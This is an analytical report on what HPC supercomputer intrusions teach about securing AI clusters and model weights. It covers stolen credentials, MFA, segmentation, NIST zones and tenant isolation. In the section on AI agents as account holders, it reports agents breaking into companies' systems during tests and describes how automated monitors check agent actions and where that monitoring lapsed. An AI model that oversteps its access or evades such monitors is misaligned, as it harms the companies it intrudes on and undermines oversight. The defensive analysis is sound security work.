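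Intrusions into such machines would be the best available evidence about threats to frontier AI clusters, but the public may never hear of them. Los Alamos planned to move Venado to a classified network, and laboratories that do nuclear weapons work have strong reasons not to publish incident reports.

### AI agents as account holders

An AI agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a command line. To do research or engineering work, it needs permission to read files, run programs and start jobs. An operator that grants this permission is giving access to a user that isn't a person, whether the agent has its own account or acts through an employee's.

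Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. That is nearly six for every employee. It is also more than the 17,000 people who have accounts at NCSA, although few of those people are logged in at the same moment, and many of the agents may share an employee's permissions.

HPC centers have long given accounts to automated users simpler than AI agents, such as scripts that copy files every night. Intruders can steal a script's credentials, but the script repeats the same steps, so a departure from them is easy to notice. An agent decides what to do next as it works, and two agents with the same assignment may open different files and write different programs. The intrusion record includes no agents with accounts, so we can't use it to estimate how often agents misuse their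 access or how often attackers take control of them.

Agents also make automated activity a weaker sign of an attack. Many of the scanners that Yang and colleagues studied were recognizable by their regular timing. Thousands of commands in quick succession from a human researcher's account would also look suspicious, but rapid automated activity is normal on a platform with 30,000 agents.

In another respect, agents are easier to supervise than people. Anthropic uses an automated monitor to check every agent action on the platform before it takes effect. In August the company analyzed more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total. University researchers would be unlikely to accept a system that inspected each command and sometimes refused to run it.

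A second system reviews agents' work afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to human reviewers. Analysts at NCSA are similarly short of time, but Anthropic relies much more on AI systems to decide what people should review.

These are the company's own figures, and they don't include the harmful actions that the monitors missed. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents rarely attempt anything dangerous or that the monitor often fails to recognize it. Monitoring has also had gaps. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). In a letter to OpenAI, members of Congress cited a Reuters report that monitoring systems had been disconnected during some earlier tests of OpenAI's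 models (Rozen, 2026, *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*).

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its own agents had entered three companies' systems during security tests, as Rozen also reports. In a typical NCSA case, an outsider steals an account and uses it to attack the center or others. The agents already had access to their developers' computers, so the attacks could begin without a stolen account.

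Agents that act for employees make it harder to investigate suspicious activity on an account. When a researcher's account shows strange activity at NCSA, an analyst can call the researcher and ask whether it was theirs. If it wasn't, somebody else probably has the password. Where employees have agents, the employee's own agent may also have acted without being asked, and the employee may not know. To tell these cases apart, the company needs records that separate each agent's actions from the employee's, and an intruder who obtains administrator rights may be able to alter those records.

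## Stolen credentials, and which defences carry over

An intruder who gets one working password or key often uses it to look for more. In the NCSA intrusion of April 2018, someone used a researcher's account to install a doctored version of SSH. The case shows how stolen credentials can lead an intruder from one institution to the next, and Cao and colleagues describe it in enough detail to ask which defences would have helped.

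### From a British computer to an industry cluster

The researcher's password probably leaked in March 2018 from a British computer that the attackers had controlled for about a year. Cao and colleagues suggest that the attackers left NCSA alone until then partly because they didn't know which other systems they could reach from the British computer.

After using the password to log in to a shared NCSA machine, the attackers replaced its SSH program with their own build. When someone connected from there to another system and typed a password, the altered program saved the username, password and destination in a file disguised as a system library. Investigators found credentials in the file for two users across three systems. They suspect the attackers had been returning to collect the contents and empty the file, in which case the total number of stolen passwords is unknown.

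Replacing a machine's official SSH program normally requires administrator rights, and Cao and colleagues don't explain how the attackers got them. The stolen accounts also let the attackers into iForge, the cluster for industry partners, but without administrator rights. The security team checked the other machines the researcher's account could access and found no further signs of privilege escalation.

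The attackers needed only a person with accounts on both the British and American networks, not a special connection between the two. An engineer at an AI company may have accounts with a code-hosting service, several cloud providers and a hardware supplier, so attackers who steal credentials at any one of them could move on to the others in the same way.

### What NCSA learned from password guessing

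NCSA was running a system called CAUDIT at the time. Cao and colleagues report on 463 days of its operation, from February 2017 to May 2018. A router at the edge of the network blocked an average of 57 million SSH login attempts a day from addresses it had identified as hostile. The 875,491 daily guesses that NCSA's decoy recorded had got past this router. An auditing tool then tried the same usernames and passwords on NCSA's own machines.

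The audits found eight vulnerable machines. One was a storage device for HPC research data, which accepted a password that attackers had already tried on the decoy. Another was a smart device that an attacker had taken over and used to scan the university's network 696 times. The other six were computers on NCSA's internal network.

This method should work just as well at an AI company, which also has storage equipment and forgotten devices with factory passwords. Few companies could copy the decoy at the same scale, because it needs a huge block of internet addresses, which NCSA can leave unused. A company that lets staff connect only through a private network also has fewer logins that strangers can try to guess.

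CAUDIT is much less informative about stolen passwords. The only major incident in the 463 days was the April 2018 intrusion, in which the attackers didn't guess the password. So the ratio Cao and colleagues present, one success in 405 million attempts, doesn't measure a credential thief's chance of getting in. The researchers also found no repeated guessing against a real NCSA username, and they infer that attackers with a stolen account wait to use it until they are confident it will work.

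Cao and colleagues say CAUDIT contributed to a fall in critical incidents, from about 30 a year in 2000–2010 to two a year in 2017–2018. Most of that fall must have another cause, because NCSA recorded only two incidents in 2014, the year before it installed CAUDIT's first part, the router.

After analyzing its incidents, NCSA introduced two rules. Users must protect their private SSH keys with a passphrase, so that a thief who copies the key file can't use it immediately. They must also hash the names in the list that SSH keeps of every machine they have connected to. Hashing turns the names into codes that SSH can check but a person can't read, so an intruder can't simply use the list as a directory of further targets.

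Both rules take little effort and would suit an AI company, but a center can't fully enforce the first. Davenport (2026), in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, explains that an administrator has the user's public key but can't tell whether the matching private key has a passphrase, or even which computer it is on. A company can check this if it manages its employees' laptops. Davenport, who led the University of Bath's response to the 2020 European intrusions, also warns that SSH's settings file can hold the names, usernames and keys for other systems. That file stays readable even if the list of past connections is hashed.

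Neither rule would have protected a password typed into the altered program at NCSA, which recorded the destination as well.

### Multifactor authentication

Many US centers now have to use multifactor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity to the password. The Department of Energy requires two factors at every gateway that gives command-line access to its facilities, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Two-Factor Authentication*. Users at the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in California type their password followed by a six-digit code that changes every 30 seconds, according to NERSC's *Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA)*.

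Multi-factor authentication (MFA) transfers to AI companies almost unchanged, and they should find it easier to introduce. *What Deploying MFA Taught Us About Changing Infrastructure* reports that NERSC staff found the hard part of the change was social. A supercomputing centre has to persuade thousands of scientists who work for someone else, while a company can hand out the equipment on an employee's first day.

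A company can also choose a stronger second factor. A fake login page can ask for a six-digit code and pass it to the real site before it expires. A hardware security key is harder to phish because it checks the site's address before responding. The University of Bristol requires these keys for the administrators of Isambard-AI, a UK supercomputer designed for 5,448 Nvidia chips. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of administrators at around 20. Requiring a hardware key from everyone who can read model weights would be a modest expense for an AI company.

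Multifactor login protects only the systems that require it. NCSA introduced two-factor login in 2010 and 2011, yet in April 2018 a stolen password was apparently enough to enter a shared machine. Account recovery can also weaken the protection. A NERSC user who has lost their phone enters a password and receives a one-time code by email, so an attacker with access to both the password and the mailbox could get past the second factor. AI companies also have to replace lost phones and keys, and an attacker may find it easier to deceive the help desk than to defeat the login system.

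The protection also largely ends once a user has logged in. NIST's draft *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) calls for multifactor login to enter an HPC system but allows connections between its machines without it, as long as the user keeps the same identity. The draft also notes that centers often let logins last indefinitely, because an interruption can ruin long jobs, which AI researchers also run. An attacker who takes over a session after the employee has logged in does not need to steal the second factor.

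### Certificates that expire

Some centers have replaced passwords with SSH keys. SciNet, the University of Toronto's HPC consortium, began a campaign to move users to keys in October 2021, when 38% of users on its Niagara cluster were using them. By mid-January 2022 that had risen to 89%, and SciNet moved the rest by turning off password login on January 22. *Cybersecurity Training for Users of Remote Computing* (Ponce and van Zon, 2023) credits training sessions for much of the steady rise.

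SSH keys are practically impossible to guess, but thieves can copy them. Attackers tried 159 different keys on CAUDIT's decoy, none of which were in the collections of bad keys the researchers checked. No two source addresses used the same key. Cao and colleagues suspect that attackers had taken the keys from compromised machines or extracted them from devices, and that some were for sale privately. Stolen SSH credentials also helped the 2020 intruders move between European centers, according to Duo's *Supercomputer sites still struggling after attacks*.

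An SSH key that a user makes never expires, so it works until somebody removes it. NERSC has banned such keys, as its *Using sshproxy* explains. Users now log in with a password and a code to get a key with a signed certificate that lasts 24 hours by default. A key stolen at a random moment in that period will work for another 12 hours on average.

Isambard-AI uses a similar system. A researcher runs a small program that sends a public key to the centre and opens a login page. The centre confirms the researcher's identity with their university and looks up their projects in its own records. It then signs a short-lived certificate that lists the accounts the researcher may use. If the researcher leaves the university, the next login fails. GÉANT, which runs the identity service that Isambard-AI uses for most academic logins, sees the broad support for SSH certificates as this approach's main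 advantage.

The system took less than six months to complete, so an AI company could plausibly build one too. There is less evidence about how well the system resists attack. Alam and colleagues wrote soon after the machine's first phase, with 168 chips, went into service. They describe a working design and a successful workshop with 45 trainees, but no attempted intrusions.

An AI company could simplify the design. Isambard-AI has to rely on universities to identify their own staff, and it needs a separate login service for users from companies and government bodies outside the academic system. An AI company can confirm its employees' identities itself and issue certificates only to laptops it manages.

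Expiry protects against a thief who copies a key and leaves, but much less against one who stays on the user's computer. In the NCSA case, an attacker had controlled the British computer for about 13 months when the researcher logged in from it. If the researcher had renewed a certificate there every day, the attacker could have taken each new one. Expiry also doesn't normally end a connection that is already open, so an operator needs a way to cut off active users. Isambard-AI has a kill switch that people outside its team can use to disconnect one user or close the entire SSH service.

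Agent forwarding also lets an intruder use a key without stealing it. An SSH agent is a program on the user's laptop that holds a key and answers login requests with it. With forwarding on, a remote machine can pass these requests back to the laptop, so the user can log in from there to other machines without copying the key. An intruder with administrator rights on the remote machine can make the same requests for as long as the user stays connected. NERSC's suggested settings turn forwarding on, which is convenient for users who move between its systems.

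*Hopper* (2021), which presents a system for detecting lateral movement, includes a simulated attack of this kind on a company network. The attacker started from an engineer's laptop and after three logins reached a machine that a system administrator had recently entered over SSH. The attacker then used the administrator's credentials, which a forwarded agent could have provided, to enter the server that managed user permissions and SSH keys. The detector ranked the path among the month's ten most suspicious because its connections were rare. The attack is relevant to an AI company because the equivalent server there may control who can reach the weights. Turning off agent forwarding for administrators would be a simple precaution.

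### Separate keys for each person and purpose

The stolen credentials did more damage in April 2018 because they worked on more than one system. Isambard-AI limits such damage by giving each user a different account name for every project, so a certificate can specify which projects its holder may enter. Administrators also need separate permission for each service, so no administrator account works everywhere.

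Research groups sometimes need a common account, for example to manage a shared dataset. Giving every member a copy of the same key is risky because one careless member can expose the account, and investigators can't tell from the logs whose copy an intruder used. NERSC offers collaboration accounts, but each member logs in with a personal password and code to get a key for the account. The center can therefore know who requested each key, although members still act under one name once inside.

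AI companies can apply the same rule to employees fairly easily, but it is harder to apply between machines. For example, many clusters that use Slurm rely on a program called MUNGE to confirm who submitted a job, and MUNGE depends on one secret key that every node must hold. An intruder who gains administrator rights on a single node can read that key. Both academic centers and AI companies use Slurm, so this weakness carries over directly, and giving every person a separate key doesn't remove it.

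### Warning other sites

CAUDIT also sent the decoy's records to ten other sites, nine in the United States and one in Singapore, so that they could block the same attackers. The network could carry 5,000 alerts a second, but Cao and colleagues describe it as underused. Only the Singapore University of Technology and Design both sent and received alerts. The main American participants received NCSA's alerts but sent none back because of their organizations' policies.

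These alerts report failed guesses, so a thief who logs in correctly the first time doesn't trigger an alert. The most useful warning in the April 2018 case was the specific one NCSA gave the British computer's administrator. If someone had noticed the British computer's compromise in 2017 and told the institutions where its users had accounts, NCSA could have changed the researcher's password before anyone misused it.

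Such warnings can travel slowly even when everyone wants to help. Davenport recalls that in 2020 a warning from the German center at Jülich reached the team running ARCHER, Britain's national supercomputer, through the German and British branches of the supercomputer maker Cray. His own university's filters classified emails about the incident as spam.

AI companies have more reasons than academic computing centres to hesitate before reporting a stolen credential, because they compete with one another and the admission may alarm customers and investors. But they also share cloud providers, software and contractors, so one supplier's compromise can threaten several of them within hours. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an agreement under which its members share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Such sharing helps only after someone notices that a credential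 has been stolen, and outsiders can't tell how quickly members would then report it, even though speed matters most in that case.

### Credentials that belong to machines

The defences described so far are designed for people logging in. Programs also need to prove their identity, and AI companies run many more programs that do this than a typical HPC center does. A program may have its own identity, called a service account, and may present a cloud token, a string of characters that shows an online service what the program is allowed to do. Companies also run build systems, which automatically test new code and turn it into finished software. These systems hold the secrets needed to download private code and publish the result.

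HPC centers have some machine credentials too. NERSC reviews requests for long-lasting SSH keys and approves some for automated work, and NCSA was running a Kubernetes cluster by 2018. But the records of intrusions deal mostly with people's accounts, so they are little help in estimating how often attackers steal machine credentials.

The K2 Team used a scheduled job to copy completed model checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage. Nobody is present to enter a one-time code when such a job runs, so its credential has to work without one. An intruder who obtained that credential might be able to steal the checkpoints without attacking any employee who works on the model.

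Short credential lifetimes still help, because a cloud provider can automatically issue tokens to a running program and replace them every few hours, leaving no permanent key to copy. But other code on the same machine can often request a token the same way. If an attacker controls the machine, replacing tokens more often achieves little, just as daily certificates would have achieved little on the British computer.

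Decoys transfer well to machine credentials. A company can leave a fake cloud key where intruders are likely to look and raise an alarm when someone tries to use it. Legitimate programs have no reason to use the key, so an alert would be much easier to interpret than an unusual login by a researcher.

### Incidents at AI companies and their suppliers

Recent incidents suggest that machine credentials are a serious weakness in the AI industry. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including secret keys and users' chats. DeepSeek secured the database after Wiz reported it, but the public doesn't know whether an attacker had found it first. A similar mistake had let an intruder into NCSA in November 2021.

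The same year, an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published an API key on the code-hosting site GitHub. GitGuardian, a company that searches for exposed secrets, alerted the employee on March 2. The key still worked on April 30, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. According to the journalist Brian Krebs, the key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models. If it had expired after 24 hours, it would have been useless two months earlier. Anyone who found the key could have used the models but couldn't have downloaded their weights, as was also true of the contractors who obtained an Anthropic API key in 2026.

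A breach at one supplier can expose many customers. Attackers entered Salesloft's GitHub account and then the cloud systems of Drift, a sales chatbot the software company owned, where they stole tokens. In August 2025 they used the tokens to copy records that Drift's customers kept with Salesforce, and searched those records for more credentials, including keys to Amazon's cloud. Google estimated that the theft could have affected more than 700 organizations. The attack followed the same pattern as the one in April 2018, but it used tokens instead of a researcher's password and potentially exposed hundreds of organizations. Multifactor login for the customers' employees did not prevent the theft, because the customers had already authorized Drift to connect.

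A breach at a supplier can make credential theft easier even if the supplier holds no credentials. OpenAI disclosed in November 2025 that an intruder at Mixpanel, which analyzed traffic on OpenAI's developer website, had exported the names and email addresses of some API customers. The data included no passwords or keys, but it would help someone write a convincing phishing message.

In March 2026 attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source program that many developers use to send requests to different AI models. The malicious code searched the machines it was installed on for SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets. LiteLLM's maintainers traced the breach to a compromised security scanner that ran in their build system. Mercor, which supplies AI developers with contractors to help train their models, confirmed that the attack had affected it.

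NCSA's users also download and compile outside code, so malicious software is a familiar danger at HPC centers. The build system increases that danger because one stolen publishing credential can put an attacker's code on thousands of machines whose owners have done nothing unusual. Temporary publishing credentials would give a thief less time to use a stolen one, but malicious code inside the build system could still wait for the next release and use the new credential.

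None of these incidents is known to have exposed the weights of a frontier model. They are a biased sample, because outside researchers found some of them and others affected too many customers to stay private. They still suggest that attackers who steal one machine credential will use it to look for others, as the intruders at NCSA did with passwords.

A company can prepare for this by limiting what each credential can do. A job that copies checkpoints to a backup store needs permission to add files there, but not to read or delete existing ones. If the job's cloud token lacks those extra permissions, a thief couldn't use it to download earlier checkpoints. The job must still be able to read new checkpoints on the cluster, so an intruder who took over the job could read them too.

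## Moving through the cluster, and what segmentation stops

A stolen password or key usually opens one account on one machine. How far an intruder can get from there depends on segmentation, the division of a network into zones so that access to one doesn't give access to the rest. In May 2020, intruders with stolen university accounts entered supercomputers across Europe and got far enough that operators shut out all users, in some cases for weeks.

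### The European intrusions of May 2020

ARCHER, Britain's national supercomputer in Edinburgh, closed to users on May 11. Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* reported that they could not log in or submit new work, but queued jobs would keep running. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the operators blamed an exploit on the login nodes and had to replace every password and SSH key.

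An email about ARCHER reached the University of Bath late that night. Davenport recounts that by the next afternoon his colleagues had identified an account with onward access to Balena, Bath's machine, which had 3,000 processor cores and about 400 users. That evening the administrator saw no sign that anyone had gained root (full administrator rights on Linux), and Davenport approved a temporary block on outgoing connections. A day later the administrator decided that the intruders had compromised Balena, and the team took it offline.

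Just before midnight on May 13, one of Britain's regional centers sent Bath the names of two files that its own intruder had used. One, `.fonts`, was a setuid program, which runs with the rights of the file's owner no matter who starts it. If root owns the file, any user who runs it can act as root. Creating a setuid file owned by root requires root access, so the intruders must have first gained root some other way, and `.fonts` gave them a quick way back. The other file, `.low`, erased their traces from the system's logs, according to Cado Security's *Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020).

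Reports from other countries followed within days. Silicon UK's *Supercomputers Across Europe Shut Down After Crypto-Mining Attacks* lists a cluster in Barcelona, the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) in Bavaria, several systems at Jülich, and machines in Dresden, Munich and Switzerland. SiliconANGLE (2020) counted at least a dozen supercomputers in four countries, and Duo reported at least one more victim in the United States.

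Bath reopened Balena on May 22. At LRZ, jobs were still running on June 1, but nobody could connect from outside. In the LRZ interview *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020), the center's director, Dieter Kranzlmüller, said he planned to let users back in only between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., when staff could watch more closely. Everyone would need new passwords and keys, and the center would have to reinstall its machines step by step.

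### What the centers confirmed and what others inferred

TechRadar reported in *Hackers turn supercomputers into cryptocurrency mining rigs* that none of the affected organizations had published details at the time. Much of the press coverage drew on an advisory and malware samples from the incident team of the European Grid Infrastructure (EGI), a federation of research computing centers, so several articles that agree may rest on one source.

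The evidence is strongest for the use of stolen accounts. EGI's advisory described an attacker moving between victims with compromised SSH credentials, Kranzlmüller gave the same explanation for LRZ, and Davenport's team found evidence of it at Bath. The regional center's message is direct evidence that intruders gained root access on at least one machine.

Nobody has publicly established which flaw gave the attackers root. Cado Security quoted an anonymous Slashdot commenter who claimed to work in British HPC and suggested a Linux flaw with a 2019 catalogue number. Davenport thinks it was a zero-day, and in June 2026 he said people without access to classified information still didn't know. The difference matters to an AI company because prompt patching would have stopped an attack through the 2019 flaw but not through a zero-day.

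The evidence that the intruders were mining cryptocurrency is mixed. SecurityWeek reported that EGI had described two incidents that "may or may not be correlated", in which the attackers used some machines to mine and others to relay traffic. In a May 20 statement, EGI (2020) reported mining malware only "in some instances" and said it had no evidence that its federation's own data centers were affected. The University of Edinburgh called reports of mining on ARCHER incorrect, according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). Kranzlmüller considered mining an unproven hypothesis, and Davenport suspected it might be camouflage.

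Cado Security argued that the two incidents were linked because attackers in both logged in from the same compromised computer in Kraków. The mining server from one incident also shared a security certificate with a machine on a Chinese research network that appeared in both. This is fair evidence of a common operator, but it doesn't show that every center that closed had miners on its machines.

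The intruders connected through two networks in China as well as the one in Kraków, which led some commentators to blame China. Kranzlmüller said there was no evidence for this. An attacker can route a connection through any computer they control, so the networks are weak evidence of who the intruders were.

The date of the first intrusion is just as uncertain. SiliconANGLE believed that ARCHER was the first target, but Davenport told his university there was strong evidence that sites in Germany were attacked before the UK. Kranzlmüller mentioned in passing that the first hacks dated from the beginning of the year. The physicist Helling (2020) found both files on a server, dated April 5, 2018. An ordinary system file in the same folder had the same date, so the intruders may well have copied that date to make their files less conspicuous.

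The intruders could jump between centers because, as Davenport explains, heavy academic users and their research students get accounts on as many machines as they can. AI companies don't give accounts to their rivals' staff, so an intruder couldn't move from one developer to another in the same way. But if an employee has accounts at several cloud providers, an intruder could still use them to move between providers. The step from an ordinary account to root applies more directly to AI clusters, since they and academic clusters both typically run Linux.

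### Why clusters are flat inside

A network is flat if anyone who reaches one machine can reach most of the others without further checks. HPC systems tend to be flat because their designers wanted thousands of nodes to work as one computer.

The shared file system usually relies on each node's operating system to decide who may read a file. This works as long as every node can be trusted. Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues warn in *High-Performance Computing Security* (NIST SP 800-223, 2024) that a rogue machine able to attach the file system would control all the data on it. They add that root access on one compute node may be equivalent to root access on every system in the cluster, depending on the configuration.

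Programs that run across many nodes also trust one another. Most scientific codes exchange data through the Message Passing Interface (MPI), whose common implementations don't encrypt the traffic or check who is at the other end. Prout, Reuther and colleagues (2024), in *HPC with Enhanced User Separation*, report that attempts to add these protections have found few users. The main reason is that the protections slow communication. A delay of a few milliseconds hardly matters when a web page loads, but it would cripple a parallel program if added to every direct memory transfer.

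Security fixes can also slow a cluster down. Prout and colleagues cite performance losses of 15 to 40% from the patches for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws disclosed in 2018. Training relies mostly on GPUs and would lose less to those patches, but a 15% loss of speed from any cause would add about 16 days to a 90-day run.

Fast traffic is hard to inspect as well as slow to encrypt. Most monitoring software works in the operating system, which direct memory access can bypass. At the edge of the system, many centers place data transfer nodes outside the usual firewall because it can't keep up with large files. NIST suggests inspecting a copy of the traffic while the original passes through. Analysts can then discover a theft, but perhaps only after the files have gone.

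Long jobs also delay patching. Bath updated Balena only about once a year, since a single job could last a week and clearing all jobs from the machine could take longer. An AI company has less reason to wait, because hardware failures already interrupt its training runs often. Engineers could use some of those stops to bring in patched nodes. They would still need to test the patch first, because a small software change can slow thousands of GPUs.

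### The four zones and the NIST overlay

NIST addresses flatness by dividing the system into four zones, each with its own rules. In May 2025 it published a draft overlay, a standard list of security controls adapted to HPC. The draft, by Guo and colleagues, contains 288 controls, 60 of them with advice specific to HPC. Their final version, SP 800-234, came out on May 4, 2026, and still has 60 adapted controls. The table combines the threats in the 2024 guide with the draft's rules on who may log in.

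| Zone | Main threats | Who may log in | Counterpart in an AI cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Password guessing, hijacked sessions, malicious downloads, denial of service | Users and administrators | Private network gateway, identity service, login nodes |
| Management | Takeover of privileged services such as the scheduler | Administrators | Slurm or Kubernetes controllers, configuration servers |
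| Computing | Leaks between users, escape from containers, faulty or abusive programs | Administrators, and users on nodes assigned to them | GPU nodes, with the live weights in memory |
| Data storage | Deletion, corruption, mishandled files, revealing file names | Administrators; users reach their files from other zones | Checkpoints, training data, final weights |

Separate physical networks keep the zones apart. The most sensitive is the management network, which connects to a small controller in each server. Administrators can use this controller to switch the server on or off, or to install a new operating system, even when the server isn't responding. An intruder on this network could do the same. AI servers have these controllers too, so the practice of keeping them on a network that no researcher or training job can reach applies directly to AI clusters.

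The 2024 guide describes administrators logging in to the access zone and continuing from there to the management zone. If an intruder has altered the SSH program on the login node, as happened at NCSA in April 2018, the intruder could capture the credentials of an administrator who logs in this way. The draft overlay is stricter and recommends that administrators reach the management zone by a path that doesn't overlap with the one users take. An AI company has few administrators, so it can follow this advice with little difficulty.

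The overlay's advice on logging fits an AI company less well. To limit the volume of logs, the draft ranks the management zone first, then the access zone, with storage and computing last. That order makes sense where the main fear is somebody taking over the machine. But model weights are in storage and on the compute nodes, so a company worried about theft would want detailed records of who opened the checkpoint files. Keeping them would be practical, because a few thousand large files are far easier to monitor than the millions of small ones at a university.

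The overlay also starts from NIST's moderate baseline, which is meant for systems whose compromise would do serious harm. NIST's high baseline, meant for severe or catastrophic harm, might be more appropriate for a developer that believes its models could be dangerous in the wrong hands. Passing an audit against SP 800-234 would be good evidence that a company follows sound general practice, but much weaker evidence that it could withstand an attack by a state.

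### Keeping users apart at MIT Lincoln Laboratory

Dividing a cluster into zones doesn't separate users who share a zone. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defense research laboratory, has worked on that problem for more than twenty years. Nearly all the lab's users write code but few are professional programmers, so Prout and colleagues gave up on making everyone's software secure and instead tried to make each user feel like the only person on the machine.

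The simplest changes are configuration settings. The laboratory set Linux to hide users' running programs from one another and Slurm to hide their jobs, which concealed user names, file paths and any secrets typed into a command. The Linux setting also protected the laboratory's systems against a Slurm flaw before the flaw was announced. Prout and colleagues say these changes have no performance penalty. On an AI cluster, the same settings would keep an intruder with an ordinary account from looking up which jobs are training the newest model and where its files are.

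The laboratory also gives each compute node to one user at a time. If a job leaves some processors idle, only more jobs from the same user can fill them. Users can open an SSH connection to a node only while they have a job on it. Large training jobs take whole nodes anyway, so a developer would lose nothing by applying the one-user rule to them. The rule might leave some GPUs idle during the thousands of small experiments that researchers run alongside.

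On an ordinary Linux system, users can make their files readable by everyone, deliberately or by mistake. The laboratory modified the core of the operating system so that users can share files only within approved project groups, each with a named person who decides who joins. This is probably the measure most worth copying. An AI developer could put each model's checkpoints in a separate group, so that one researcher's careless command would no longer expose them to the whole company.

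A firewall applies a similar test to network connections. When one program tries to connect to another, the firewall looks up which user owns each and allows the connection if the same user owns both, or if the caller's owner belongs to the receiving program's project group. Conventional firewalls decide by machine and port number, which is of little use when researchers write new programs every day and the scheduler can run them on any machine.

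*Enhancing HPC Security with a User-Based Firewall* (Prout, Arcand and colleagues, 2016) measured how much the firewall slowed traffic on a 10-gigabit network. Large transfers showed no perceptible slowdown, because the firewall checks only the start of each connection. Opening many short connections took about 90% longer with up to seven threads, each making 1,000 connections, and the slowdown rose steeply with more threads. A cache that recorded the owners in advance reduced the slowdown to about 35% for up to five threads.

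The firewall should slow training jobs little, since they open their connections at the start and keep them for as long as the job runs. The test is ten years old, though, and AI clusters use networks dozens of times faster. Much of their traffic also goes over InfiniBand. The firewall covers InfiniBand programs that first arrange the exchange over an ordinary connection, as most do, but an intruder could write one that doesn't, a gap Prout and colleagues acknowledge. Operators can divide an InfiniBand network into partitions, which restrict which nodes can communicate, and a developer could assign one to each large job.

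GPUs need separate treatment because their memory doesn't record who owns the data in it. The laboratory lets only the assigned user access a GPU, and it runs the manufacturer's clearing procedure after each job because the next user might otherwise find the previous one's data. In January 2024, researchers at the security firm Trail of Bits showed that they could read another program's leftover data on some AMD, Apple and Qualcomm chips and use it to reconstruct a language model's answers. They found no such problem on Nvidia's chips, which most AI clusters use. Clearing takes little time compared with a training job, so a developer has no good reason to skip it.

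Prout and colleagues report gains in security and reliability but no trial of attempts to break the separation. Every part of the separation also depends on the operating system. Someone using a researcher's stolen account would be confined to that researcher's files and groups, but an intruder with root could act as any user on the node and read whatever that user can read. The separation would have contained the 2020 intruders while they were using stolen accounts, but done much less once they had root.

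### The training job is already in the right zone

These measures work at an HPC center because its users don't need one another's files. Separating a climate scientist's files from a chemist's prevents theft without hindering either's work. A training job can't be separated from the weights in this way because it has to read and write them throughout training.

An attacker who controls the job therefore doesn't need root, lateral movement or access to another zone. It might be enough to steal the account of a researcher who can launch the job, get the job to import a malicious library, or change the training code through a compromised AI agent. The file permissions, firewall and scheduler would all allow the attacker's actions, because the job is authorized to perform them.

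Separating projects also limits the damage from a stolen account less at an AI company than at an academic center. If each of NCSA's 17,000 users could reach only their own project, one stolen account would expose one project. If 100 employees work on an AI developer's best model, limiting access to that group keeps out the few thousand other employees, but any one of the 100 accounts may still expose the whole model.

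A developer can still restrict access to the job by running it under an identity that no person can log in with and accepting only code that a second employee has reviewed. Researchers could then propose changes but couldn't open a command line on the nodes. By contrast, MIT Lincoln Laboratory lets users connect to nodes where their jobs are running. These restrictions would slow debugging, and researchers who study a model's internals would need another way to access the weights. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it required two people to authorize access to weights, which applies a similar check to people rather than code.

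Reinforcement learning offers a better place for a security boundary, because the machine that runs a model-written program needs the program's text but not the weights. A boundary here stops a faulty or hostile program from reaching the weights and has little effect on the speed of the training step. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it used gVisor, which adds a layer between a container and the operating system, for some higher-risk tasks. In 2026 it went further and required stronger isolation for model-written code.

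Another option, which OpenAI proposed in 2024, is to send encrypted weights to GPUs and let each GPU decrypt them only after it proves that it is genuine and unmodified. This could stop a thief who had root on the server or worked for the cloud provider. It wouldn't stop theft through the training code, which runs where the weights are readable.

### Zero trust inside a cluster

A zero-trust system does not trust a connection just because it comes from inside the network. Before each new access, it checks who is asking and often which device they are using. Isambard-AI, the British supercomputer with short-lived certificates, uses this approach for logins and for its administrators' services.

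Checking identity before every exchange of data is harder between compute nodes, because it would make thousands of GPUs wait. In their draft overlay, Guo and colleagues recommend single sign-on within the system where appropriate, and they accept that encrypting internal traffic may not be practical yet. The sensible compromise is probably to verify the user, the code and the nodes when a job starts, then let those nodes communicate freely with one another but with nothing else. An intruder inside the job could still reach everything in it, but one who entered through a small experiment couldn't reach the flagship model's nodes.

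OpenAI's 2024 account is broadly similar. It describes permission rules for each workload on the company's Kubernetes clusters and network policies that limit what a workload can contact. OpenAI gave no test results, so outsiders can't tell how well these controls work. Its later removal of shared services suggests that it had found too little segmentation in some of its research environment. Meta's description of its two research clusters focuses on reliability and reveals little about what would stop an attacker with a researcher's stolen account from reaching another team's files.

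### Tenant isolation on rented machines

A developer that rents its cluster also depends on the barriers between the provider's customers, or tenants. The NIST overlay offers limited help here, since its draft says a system with several tenants may need its own overlay. The best public evidence comes from security researchers who rented a service and tried to break out of their part of it.

In 2024, researchers at the security company Wiz uploaded a malicious model to Hugging Face's service for running models. Loading the model ran their code inside a container on a shared Kubernetes cluster. From there, they obtained the server's credentials from the cloud provider's internal metadata service, which gave them enough access to the cluster to put other customers' data at risk. Hugging Face fixed the problem after Wiz reported it.

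The same year, Wiz described an attack on SAP AI Core, a service companies use to train and run their own models. The researchers started an ordinary training job. A firewall limited what the job could contact, but it exempted a user ID reserved for the system's own network software, and the job could run under that ID. Beyond the firewall, they found shared storage that held other customers' code and training data and required no password. They also reached an old management program that gave them full control of the cluster. SAP fixed the flaws before Wiz published them.

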